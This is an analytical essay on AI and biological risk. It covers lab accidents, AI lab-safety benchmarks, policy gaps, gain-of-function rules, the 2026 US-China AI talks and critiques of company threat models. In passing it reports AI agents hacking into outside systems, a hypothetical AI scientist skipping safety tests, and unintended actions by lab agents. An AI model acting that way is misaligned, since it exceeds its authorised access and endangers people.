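*Matthew Meselson*, Brickley's profile of the biologist, describes the outbreak as an accident that the Soviet government caused while breaking an international agreement. Arms control or ordinary maintenance could have prevented it. Inspectors with a right of entry might have ended the program, and a checklist for the filters would have kept the spores inside even if the program continued. The threat of retaliation, which is supposed to restrain governments, does not prevent maintenance errors such as failing to replace a filter.

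Specialists use "biosafety" to mean protection against accidents and "biosecurity" to mean protection against theft and misuse. Himmel (2023), in *Biosecurity Risk Assessment in the Life Sciences*, quotes the World Health Organization's definitions of both but warns that the boundary is blurry and that the terms don't translate equally well into every language.

Later accidents happened mostly in ordinary research and industry. In 2004 researchers at a Beijing institute caught SARS, and the World Health Organization counted nine cases and one death in the outbreak that followed. British investigators traced a 2007 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in cattle to Pirbright, the site of a government laboratory and a vaccine maker. In 2014 the CDC announced that it might have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax because a laboratory had not killed its samples properly. In 2019 bacteria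 escaped from an animal vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, and more than 10,000 people later tested positive for infection.

No one has established whether COVID-19 belongs on this list. The CIA said in January 2025 that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one, but it had low confidence in that judgment. In June 2025 a World Health Organization expert group found that the available evidence favored natural spread from animals. The group could not rule out a laboratory leak, partly because China had not shared the data the group had requested.

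The answer matters a great deal for how dangerous accidents look. CNAS cites an estimate of nearly 29 million deaths from the pandemic. Suppose that there is only a 10 percent chance that a laboratory caused it, and spread the expected deaths over the 47 years since Sverdlovsk:

0.1 × 29,000,000 / 47 ≈ 62,000 deaths a year

Righetti's median estimate for lone actors today was about 2,000 a year. The comparison is crude, because it uses the worst event in half a century and the 10 percent is invented. It also covers total risk and doesn't show how much AI adds. But anyone who gives the laboratory explanation even a small chance has reason to think accidents have been a larger danger than lone terrorists.

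### How AI could cause or prevent accidents

The earlier formula for deliberate harm includes the chance that somebody attempts an attack, which has no meaning for an accident. A simpler one will do:

A = n × q × h

Here n is the number of experiments a year that involve dangerous material, q is the chance that a given experiment goes wrong and causes harm, and h is the average harm when that happens. If AI tripled the number of experiments, q would have to fall by two-thirds to keep the expected annual harm the same.

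GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* expects AI to increase the amount of biological work and the number of people doing it. GovAI worries especially about "grey zone" actors, such as hobbyists, new companies and poorly funded laboratories, who mean no harm but lack the training or equipment to work safely. The argument is reasonable but has little direct evidence behind it. CNAS noted in 2024 that high-risk laboratories were becoming more numerous and dangerous incidents more frequent. Both trends began before chatbots could have contributed much, however, and better reporting may explain part of the rise in incidents. Nobody seems to have compared accident rates between laboratories that use AI and those that don't.

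Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, conclude from controlled laboratory studies that tacit knowledge and physical execution remain substantial barriers. These barriers protect against terrorists, because an unskilled attacker usually fails, but they protect much less against accidents, because an unskilled experimenter can infect himself without completing anything. An AI system that gives people enough confidence to begin, but not enough skill to work safely, could therefore raise the risk of an accident while hardly changing the risk of an attack.

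There is better evidence on wrong advice. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 AI models on laboratory safety. The best model answered about 87 percent of the text-only multiple-choice questions correctly, but no model scored above 70 percent when asked to list the hazards in 404 realistic scenarios. The models were fairly good at naming common hazards (70 percent on average) but much worse at noticing how somebody might do the work improperly (53 percent). They tended to focus on one dramatic danger and miss others. The top scorer on the hazard lists ranked first partly because it wrote longer lists, and it lost its lead over two other OpenAI models when all of them had to name the same number of hazards.

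These models did better on biology than on chemistry. They date from 2024 and early 2025, but newer models have a similar weakness. *LABSHIELD* (2026) tested 33 models that interpret images and text, and found that all performed worse than human experts and consistently underestimated the most severe hazards. Models that reasoned step by step did better, but still not well enough. High multiple-choice scores were again a poor predictor of safe behavior.

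Bad advice from a chatbot can cause an accident only if someone follows it. Zhou and colleagues report a survey of graduate researchers at the University of Notre Dame in which more than 10 percent regularly used chatbots to design experiments, and more than 30 percent rated their trust in the suggestions at 3 or higher out of 5. Since 3 is the middle of the scale, this is evidence only of moderate trust. Hong and colleagues' trial, in which novices struggled to spot a chatbot's errors, is closer to direct observation of the problem, but none of these studies documents a biological accident that a chatbot caused.

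A chatbot's safety advice should be compared with the advice people would otherwise get, just as uplift is measured by comparing a chatbot with the internet. A chatbot that misses a third of the hazards may still be better than a supervisor who isn't there. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which one OpenAI model outperformed 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. A model that finds mistakes in a procedure could prevent accidents as well as failed experiments, though troubleshooting tests usually measure whether it can explain why an experiment didn't work, not whether it can tell if the experiment was safe.

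Safeguards against misuse might slightly increase the risk of laboratory accidents. Some of the virology questions that Anthropic passes to a weaker model must come from scientists asking how to handle a virus safely. Nobody seems to have measured whether this affects safety, but a company that checks whether its filters miss attackers could also check how well the weaker model answers questions about containment.

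Automated laboratories could raise or lower the risk of accidents. In a self-driving laboratory, AI plans the experiments and robots carry them out. Lalitha Sundaram of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk cites safety, efficiency and reproducibility as reasons to automate, but doubts that the physical side of biology will be easy to automate. Robots can't catch diseases, and they can log everything they do, which helps investigators after something goes wrong. *Safe-SDL* (2026) describes a design that combines such records with filtered air, ultraviolet sterilization and pressure differences that keep contaminated air from flowing into clean rooms.

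Automation also removes people who might have noticed a problem. Bengio and colleagues point out that when an AI agent acts on its own, humans have fewer chances to step in before a mistake does damage. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) offers a thought experiment in which an AI scientist optimizing for efficiency skips safety tests on cells and goes straight to experiments on animals. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) reports that unintended actions have occurred when people used self-driving laboratories through chatbot interfaces, but its example is the disclosure of personal information, which is very different from the escape of a pathogen. It also notes that someone can design an experiment on a laptop in one country and have robots carry it out in another. If that experiment caused an accident, the designer might never have seen the safety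 rules that applied there.

Design tools raise a different concern, that a new protein or organism will do something its designer didn't expect. This concern still rests entirely on argument. CNAS warned that AI could lead researchers toward promising medicines with harmful side effects. So far the surprises have mostly been failures, because AI-generated designs often don't work at all, as Bengio and colleagues observe. Researchers have used AI to generate a substantially modified virus, but it infects only bacteria. Montague ruled accidents out partly because he thinks nobody can calculate from a design whether an organism would spread. But if he is right, a well-meaning scientist can't prove by calculation that a design is safe either.

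### What the AI documents say about accidents

CNAS says that, in biological policy generally, policymakers underrate accidents. GovAI says more narrowly that assessments of AI and biology have concentrated on deliberate misuse and neglected accidents. The main policy documents allow a partial check.

| Document | Biological accidents | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|
| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Absent from the main biosecurity measures, which concern malicious actors | Screening of DNA orders, sharing of customer data, tests of AI models |
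| Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety frameworks | Absent from the biological thresholds | Stronger safeguards once a model could help people make a weapon |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, July 2025 | Named beside attacks | Companies that sign must assess the risk and keep it acceptable |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Absent; the biological clause covers weapons | Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents |
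| *International AI Safety Report*, February 2026 | Laboratory biosafety appears as a remedy | No requirements or policy recommendations |

Before the Action Plan was finished, NTI advised the administration that AI could increase the risk of "deliberate or accidental release" of harmful agents. The final plan, as annotated in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), refers to technologies that malicious actors might misuse or steal, and more generally to unforeseen risks. The narrower wording may have made little practical difference, because the plan adopted NTI's first recommendation, which was to screen DNA orders.

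SB 53 defines a catastrophic biological risk as the risk that a model gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a weapon, in an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. If a model gave a vaccine factory bad advice about decontamination and 60 people died, the biological clause would not apply, because the factory was not making a weapon. Another clause covers models that escape their developer's or user's control, but giving a wrong answer would not count as escaping control.

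The EU code would cover the vaccine factory more easily, because it lists the risk of enabling chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear "attacks or accidents", but its explanation of that risk is mostly about malicious actors and weapons. A company could sign the code, run the usual tests of whether novices can plan an attack, and write only one sentence about accidents.

Company frameworks have the same gap, though for a more understandable reason, because Anthropic and OpenAI define their biological thresholds by what a model would enable someone to make. A student who infects herself while following a chatbot's instructions has not made anything those thresholds cover. OpenAI's Critical level comes closest to covering an accident, since a model can reach it by producing a dangerous agent without human help, which could in principle happen without anyone intending harm.

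Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society, and they put all of biology under malicious use. Their chapter on malfunctions covers unreliable AI in medicine, law and software. It mentions scientific research as a sensitive setting for AI agents but does not discuss biological laboratories in detail. A biological accident that begins with a chatbot's wrong answer belongs partly in each chapter, so it can easily be left out of both.

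Some analysts who discuss accidents mostly leave them out when they propose remedies. Most of CNAS's recommendations are about misuse, and it wanted governments to test AI models across "the full bioweapons lifecycle". The Federation of American Scientists included accidental harm in the scope of its 2025 meeting. A background paper for the meeting discussed laboratory safety, but its list of policy options concentrated on uplift, screening and access to models, though better testing and coordination could help with accidents too. This gives some support to GovAI's complaint, because these analysts had no wish to ignore accidents.

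Policy can defensibly leave out most laboratory accidents. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, in its commentary on the Action Plan, argues that the government can't test AI models for every capability that might contribute to an accident or an attack, and should concentrate on pandemic-scale risks. Most accidents are far smaller. But the same rule would include any accident that could start a pandemic, so it justifies ignoring only small accidents. In The Cipher Brief's *Assessing the Dangers of AI and Biosecurity*, Tom Inglesby, the center's director, named both accidents and deliberate misuse as possible results of AI.

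### Policy on risky pathogen research

Saying that attention to terrorists has taken money, staff or rules away from laboratory safety is a stronger claim than saying that AI policy omits laboratory accidents. A search of AI documents can't establish the stronger claim, because governments mostly regulate laboratory safety in other documents. Americans have argued for more than a decade about gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily, to learn how it might evolve. Opponents fear both a leak and that published results could help an attacker.

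In 2024 the Biden administration wrote a new policy on such experiments, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. Trump signed an executive order the day before. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy, although institutions had already prepared to follow it.

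The order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), warns that unrestricted dangerous research could lead to "widespread mortality" and a damaged public health system. This could happen without anyone intending harm. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) lists an end to federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, and in others with too little oversight. Lathrop GPM's *Trump Executive Order Restricts Funding for Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* explains that agencies were to suspend funding for such research within the United States until the new policy was ready. The National Institutes of Health then gave grant holders until the end of June 2025 to review their projects and report any that might qualify.

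The 120-day deadline for a replacement passed in early September 2025, and the White House published its policy on high-risk research in July 2026, about ten months late. The policy is the best evidence against the claim that federal policymakers have forgotten about accidents, but an official who read only AI documents might miss it.

The politics of the order differed from those of AI policy. Trump justified it partly by the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, a justification that Fierce Biotech's *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory* criticized. "Unsupported" goes too far if it means that there is no evidence at all, but the government had also presented an unresolved question as settled. NTI's *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* welcomed the attempt to prevent accidents and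 misuse but warned that the order threatened research that pandemic preparedness depends on. If NTI is right, the order could make an accident less likely but increase the harm from the next outbreak, whatever its cause.

The separate rules for accidents have gaps of their own. Rules that depend on federal grants don't cover a private company or a hobbyist. Trump's order called for a strategy to track risky research that has no federal funding, but a strategy has no binding force until it is turned into rules. The registration system that Congress strengthened after the anthrax letters covers private laboratories, but only if they hold an agent on the government's list, which may not include a newly designed organism. These gaps leave out many of the grey-zone actors GovAI worries about, though some of them are already customers of AI companies.

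### Measures useful against both

Screening DNA orders appears in both the Action Plan and Trump's order on pathogen research, but it is much better at preventing misuse than accidents. It can prevent some accidents by stopping an ambitious, well-meaning amateur who has no suitable laboratory, but it has no effect on how carefully the staff of a respected institute work once their order arrives. The Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard, also says that American screening rules don't bind the whole private market.

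Biosafety rules can also improve security. GovAI notes that a laboratory that tracks its dangerous materials and admits only trained staff will have fewer accidents and be harder to steal from unnoticed. Training and physical containment are aimed at accidents but also make unauthorized work easier to spot. GovAI wants AI companies to require proof of good biosafety before giving an organization access to their most capable biology models. OpenAI already asks applicants about misconduct, background checks and insider threats, so a biosafety requirement would be a small addition. Laboratories could use ISO 35001, a voluntary standard for managing biological risks, to show that they meet it.

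GovAI also proposes a central register of accidents and near misses involving AI, and containment standards for self-driving laboratories that specify when an experiment must stop for review. The register would supply evidence that almost every argument about AI and accidents lacks. Within a few years, it could show whether automated laboratories have fewer spills than ordinary ones, or whether people are getting hurt because they trusted a chatbot.

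Safety and security measures can conflict. Near-miss reporting works when staff can admit a mistake without losing their jobs, but a program against insider threats requires them to watch one another for suspicious behavior. A technician who has mislaid a vial may keep quiet if she expects the security office to treat her as a thief. Fear of punishment led some staff in the Soviet program to fake results. A laboratory that wants both kinds of protection probably has to keep the two reporting systems separate.

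Outbreak detection, like vaccines and drugs, is useful whatever caused the disease, but it has to be reliable enough for people to act on. According to the Federation of American Scientists, officials lost trust in the BioWatch air samplers because naturally occurring microbes repeatedly set them off. Hospitals that recognize an unusual illness quickly would help with a much wider range of events, including leaks that the people responsible try to hide, as Soviet authorities did when they blamed the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak on contaminated meat.

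## The US–China talks of 2026 and who gains from a non-state focus

President Trump met Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026. Afterwards, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on the safe handling of AI, so that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". Terrorists were an easier subject for the two governments than their own laboratories, because each has publicly questioned the other's biological work. Some critics think the focus on non-state attackers is just as convenient for AI companies.

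### What the governments agreed

The idea first came up in a Track II dialogue, in which American and Chinese specialists meet without speaking for their governments. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run the dialogue since 2019. Four participants published a set of essays in January 2026. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Kyle Chan listed seven kinds of misuse, from phishing to autonomous weapons, and called biological weapons particularly concerning. He proposed that the two countries set common limits on what models may tell users about cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, share information about people who try to misuse models, and set up a hotline in case a terrorist group attacked one country and made the other look responsible.

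Chan describes an attacker much like the one Hersman and Nelson complain about. He wrote that AI can help "unsophisticated non-state actors" develop biological or chemical weapons "at an expert level", a claim that goes well beyond what the laboratory trial with 153 novices found.

Bessent's statement in May only partly moved the subject into official talks. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI. In the remarks it quotes, only Bessent mentioned a protocol or non-state actors.

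The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to the Chinese Commerce Ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Xi then came to Washington for a summit. As it closed, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that it had produced no formal AI agreement, although US officials had announced plans for a line for reporting incidents. Soon afterwards, China's foreign ministry said the leaders had agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and hold a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The White House gave a similar account, calling the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and saying it would meet by November, as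 Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

None of the official wording in these reports mentions biology. The Straits Times lists bioweapons among the dangers both countries face, but in the reporter's own words.

On 10 November Bessent described the incident channel as still being set up. He also expected the two governments to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent later told CNBC that the leaders had also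 agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions. No written statement included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report. As of 4 December, neither government seems to have published any result or confirmed that the meeting took place.

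| Date in 2026 | Step | Who stood behind it | Non-state actors in the reported wording | Biology in the reported wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Brookings–Tsinghua essays | Unofficial participants | Yes | Yes |
| May | Protocol to keep models from non-state actors | Bessent | Yes | No |
| May | Intergovernmental dialogue | Both governments | No | No |
| September | Incident channel and regular dialogue | Both governments | No | No |
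| 10 November | Exchange of testing practices | Bessent, as an expectation | No | No |
| After 19 November | Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent, describing an unwritten understanding | No | No |
| 27 November | Next round of the dialogue | Both governments, in advance | No published result | No published result |

Bessent's protocol has not appeared, and by September the wording no longer mentioned non-state attackers. One likely reason is that OpenAI's agents had hacked into outside systems that summer, after which an "incident" was at least as likely to mean a runaway model as a terrorist. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a preview of the November round by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, mentions neither terrorists nor biology. It instead expected the two sides to define a "major risk", decide which losses of control they must report and how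 fast, and bring in more countries.

The talks are weaker evidence for the bias charge than Bessent's statement suggests. The governments agreed to talk and to warn each other but have announced no measure against biological misuse by anyone.

### Why rivals can agree on this enemy

An agreement against terrorists requires each government to police its own residents and companies, which it wants to do anyway, while an agreement about state programs would require it to answer questions about its own laboratories. Zheng Lefeng, one of the Chinese essayists, argues that cooperation against terrorists is easier because both countries want to stop third parties, and the objective is "not to constrain each other's AI development".

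Each country also benefits from the other's safeguards. Chan worries about "safety arbitrage", in which an attacker looks for whichever country's models are least restrictive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American models refuse a dangerous request 95 percent of the time and Chinese models 60 percent, and that the refusals are independent. An attacker who tries one of each gets help with probability

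1 − 0.95 × 0.60 = 43 percent

His chance would fall only to about 41 percent if the American companies raised their rate to 99 percent, but to about 10 percent if the Chinese companies raised theirs to 95 percent. The US government would therefore gain far more from better Chinese safeguards than from better American ones, but it can only ask China for them.

But the agreement requires little of either side only while the remedy is vague. China's leading models are almost all open-weight. Taken literally, Bessent's aim of keeping models away from non-state actors would require China to stop publishing their weights. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see such pressure as a backdoor attempt to hold back its AI industry. Washington would also have trouble making the demand, because the AI Action Plan praises the "geostrategic value" of open models.

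Sharing information also has risks. If governments exchanged the questions that suspected attackers had asked chatbots, as Chan suggests, each would learn something about what the other's monitoring catches. Sharing detailed biological tests would be even more sensitive, since they show which steps a country's specialists consider hard.

For these reasons MacCarthy and Schonander want modest talks in which technical experts compare tests and safeguards, and neither side makes its own precautions depend on the other's. Their proposed topics include biological weapons. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst they cite, hopes for more, including "red lines" around biosecurity, cyberattacks and military escalation. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that constrain AI development in China and, modestly, in the United States.

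Rivals can also talk about their own conduct. American and Chinese officers met in Shanghai in November to discuss unsafe encounters between their forces, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Each side can see the other's ships and aircraft, so it can tell whether they are operating safely. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Nobody checks compliance with that statement, and each government had its own reasons for the policy.

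Outsiders can't easily detect a secret biological weapons program, and both countries already promised not to have one when they joined the Biological Weapons Convention, so another unchecked promise would add little. The obstacle is verification, and it would remain even if neither government had a special interest in focusing on terrorists.

### The rejected protocol of 2001 and the resolution of 2004

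On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support a protocol for verifying compliance with the BWC. Negotiators in Geneva had spent six years on the protocol, which would have required members to declare relevant facilities, accept visits and submit to investigations when others suspected a breach. Mahley argued that it would not make compliance easier to verify, and would put national security and companies' trade secrets at risk.

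These objections were serious, since a short visit might not catch a careful cheater. But if, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues, the mere prospect of an inspection disrupts a covert program, inspections can be useful even if they don't find everything.

In September 2001, Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad of the New York Times revealed several secret American biodefense projects in *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits*. Administration officials told them that keeping such projects secret was also a significant reason for rejecting the protocol. The government regarded the work as defensive and legal, but it preferred a treaty without inspectors partly because they might have visited its own laboratories.

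Fear of terrorists can't explain that decision, which came seven weeks before the attacks of 11 September. What happened after the attacks is more suggestive. In November 2001 President Bush proposed that BWC members pass criminal laws against biological weapons and tighten security around dangerous organisms, while his officials tried to end the protocol negotiations altogether. Under most of his proposals, governments would control people within their borders.

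The Security Council made that approach binding in April 2004, when it unanimously adopted Resolution 1540. The resolution requires every state to outlaw work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by non-state actors, secure the materials and control exports. The officials behind it said existing treaties dealt mainly with governments and left a gap for terrorists and traffickers. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had exposed that gap weeks before the vote, when he confessed to running a network that sold nuclear technology.

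| | BWC protocol, 2001 | Resolution 1540, 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | What governments do | What individuals and groups do |
| What a state would have to accept | Declarations, visits and investigations | Domestic laws, security and export controls |
| Check on compliance | International inspectors | Reports that each state writes about itself |
| Reasons officials gave | It would not catch cheats and would expose secrets | Treaties left a gap for terrorists and traffickers |
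| Outcome | Washington rejected it | The Council adopted it unanimously |

The United States rejected a measure that would have let inspectors into its own facilities, and three years later sponsored one that mostly called for other countries to adopt controls the United States already had. Any other government with modern export controls would also have had few new ones to adopt. Poorer states had more new work to do, because they had to write laws and reports for weapons they had never tried to build.

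Yet concern about states continued alongside the resolution, which forbids governments to help non-state actors get these weapons. That ban would cover the scheme in Dark Winter, where Iraq seemed to be working through intermediaries. In the same years, American officials publicly accused Iraq, North Korea and others of running biological programs. They worried a great deal about state programs but didn't want a remedy that applied equally to the United States.

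### The charge against developers

The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the power of technology companies, makes a related complaint about AI. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued that the focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which they called "hypothetical and narrow themes", had crowded out discussion of how armed forces already use AI for surveillance and finding targets. Civilians' lives already depend on those systems, but no chatbot is known to have helped anyone carry out a biological attack.

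The companies have money at stake. OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its policies in January 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's safety framework sets a threshold for harm that a lawful military customer might cause. A reader who judged the companies by those frameworks alone would learn almost nothing about the risk from armies, although the frameworks cover novices in detail.

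Amodei answers that democracies need AI for their defense, and should use it in every way except those that would make them more like the autocracies they oppose. Anthropic held to that exception in early 2026, when it refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by labeling the company a supply-chain risk, and the dispute put military AI on front pages for weeks. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic talks about bioterrorism to keep military uses out of sight, though it doesn't refute AI Now's point about the frameworks.

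Supporters of open models make a different accusation, that leading AI companies want rules that would protect them from competitors. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" and of attempting a "regulatory capture of the AI industry". He was talking about warnings of AI catastrophe in general, not only biological ones. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told CNBC that he disagreed with most of this. Like the companies LeCun accused, Meta had a commercial interest in the rules, because it was then the best-known American publisher of open models. Anthropic has pointed out that it supported California's SB 53, which exempts companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue from its main duties. That exemption helps start-ups, but it would not have helped Meta.

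A focus on novice attackers benefits closed AI companies mainly because they can claim to be solving that problem. Safeguards against novices consist largely of refusals and account monitoring, which a company can enforce only on models it hosts, so a threat model built around novices makes closed models look safer than open ones. A threat model built around states would also count against open release, since North Korea can download a published model as easily as a student can. But it would make the closed companies' own record look worse, because their most visible safeguards do little against a government.

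The claim has disadvantages for a company that makes it. Amodei has written that biological filters account for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some models. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, which must have annoyed paying customers. Warnings about a product can also invite the government to restrict it. MacCarthy and Schonander recount that on 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government restricted foreign access to Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public. The government later lifted the controls on Fable but kept Mythos 5 limited to approved American users. Officials may have worried more about cyberattacks than biology, but a company that only wanted to sell more subscriptions would be unlikely to issue such warnings or block so many questions.

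### Benefit and motive

A threat can be real even when some people profit from fear of it, as fire-alarm companies do from fear of fire. To show that convenience shaped the biological threat model, and not just that the model turned out to be convenient, critics would need evidence of how people chose it.

The most direct evidence would be internal documents in which executives or officials wrote that they preferred to discuss terrorists because states or military customers were awkward to discuss. Such documents would largely settle the question. For the 2001 protocol, the officials' remarks to the New York Times come close, though the officials explained only why Washington rejected inspections, not who it thought would attack. No comparable document about AI companies or the 2026 talks seems to have become public.

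Changes in wording that follow an interest would be weaker evidence, because they usually have more than one explanation. The best candidate is the rewording of Anthropic's second biological threshold in the months before Mythos 5, which removed the reference to state programs. The change suited Anthropic, but the old wording was also very hard to test. Anthropic has also acted seemingly against its own interest, switching on costly safeguards for Claude Opus 4 simply because it could not rule out a danger. The wording of the US–China talks changed too, but it dropped non-state actors, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the governments were using the terrorist threat to draw attention away from themselves.

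People also ignored evidence. In *Propaganda or Science* (2023), the blogger 1a3orn checked the biological sources behind a policy paper that favored limits on open models, and found that they rested largely on the MIT classroom exercise, which had no comparison group, and on statements from Anthropic that outsiders could not check. This is a fair criticism of how advocates argued at the time, but it applies less to the companies, because OpenAI published its 2024 trial even though the result was not statistically significant. A better test will be how companies respond to newer results. Hong and colleagues found at most a modest benefit for novices from mid-2025 models, and developers can reasonably answer that newer models are stronger. If a repeat with current models also found little benefit, and companies still treated novices as the main danger without explaining why, the case for convenience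 would be much stronger.

Governments and companies clearly benefit from a focus on non-state attackers, but whether they chose it for that reason is mostly conjecture for now. Companies say they focus on novices because AI helps people with little skill the most, and that reasoning would lead to the same focus even if they gained nothing from it. What they leave out, such as thresholds for their own military customers, is stronger evidence of self-interest than their concern about novices.

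### Whether a shared fear leads further

The Chinese essayists offer the best defense of starting with terrorists. Qi Haotian argues for small, well-defined steps, such as parallel limits on how AI models answer chemical and biological questions, because working together builds the trust that a grand agreement would need from the start. Zheng hopes that a minimal understanding between the two countries could grow into a wider one. He points to the major powers' agreement that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable, which helped keep nuclear materials away from terrorists while the powers remained rivals.

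Some recent history supports them. The first official AI talks, in Geneva in 2024, achieved little. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the US sent technical experts, China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into trade. Two years later, the governments have a regular dialogue and plans for an incident channel, and according to Bessent, their leaders have discussed limits on their own military use of AI. Within six months, the subject widened from terrorists to the governments themselves.

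However, Biden and Xi reached their understanding on nuclear decisions in 2024, before Bessent said anything about non-state actors, so agreement on terrorists was not a necessary first step. The biological precedent is also discouraging, since the BWC still has no inspectors more than twenty years after Resolution 1540. Russia's conduct is one of many obstacles, and the resolution was not enough to overcome them. Michael O'Hanlon, the other American essayist, doubts that technical measures will be enough unless the major powers stop preparing to use new technologies against each other. Chan himself called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", in remarks The Straits Times published before the Shenzhen meeting.

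Talks about terrorists would do some good even if they led to no other agreements, since better refusals by AI models in both countries would make it harder for an attacker to find help. They would do harm if officials used them as a reason to postpone discussing state programs. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects could reduce that risk. If the experts compared tests of skilled teams as well as novices, both governments would be examining AI abilities that their own scientists could use, without having to admit to a weapons program or open a laboratory to inspectors.
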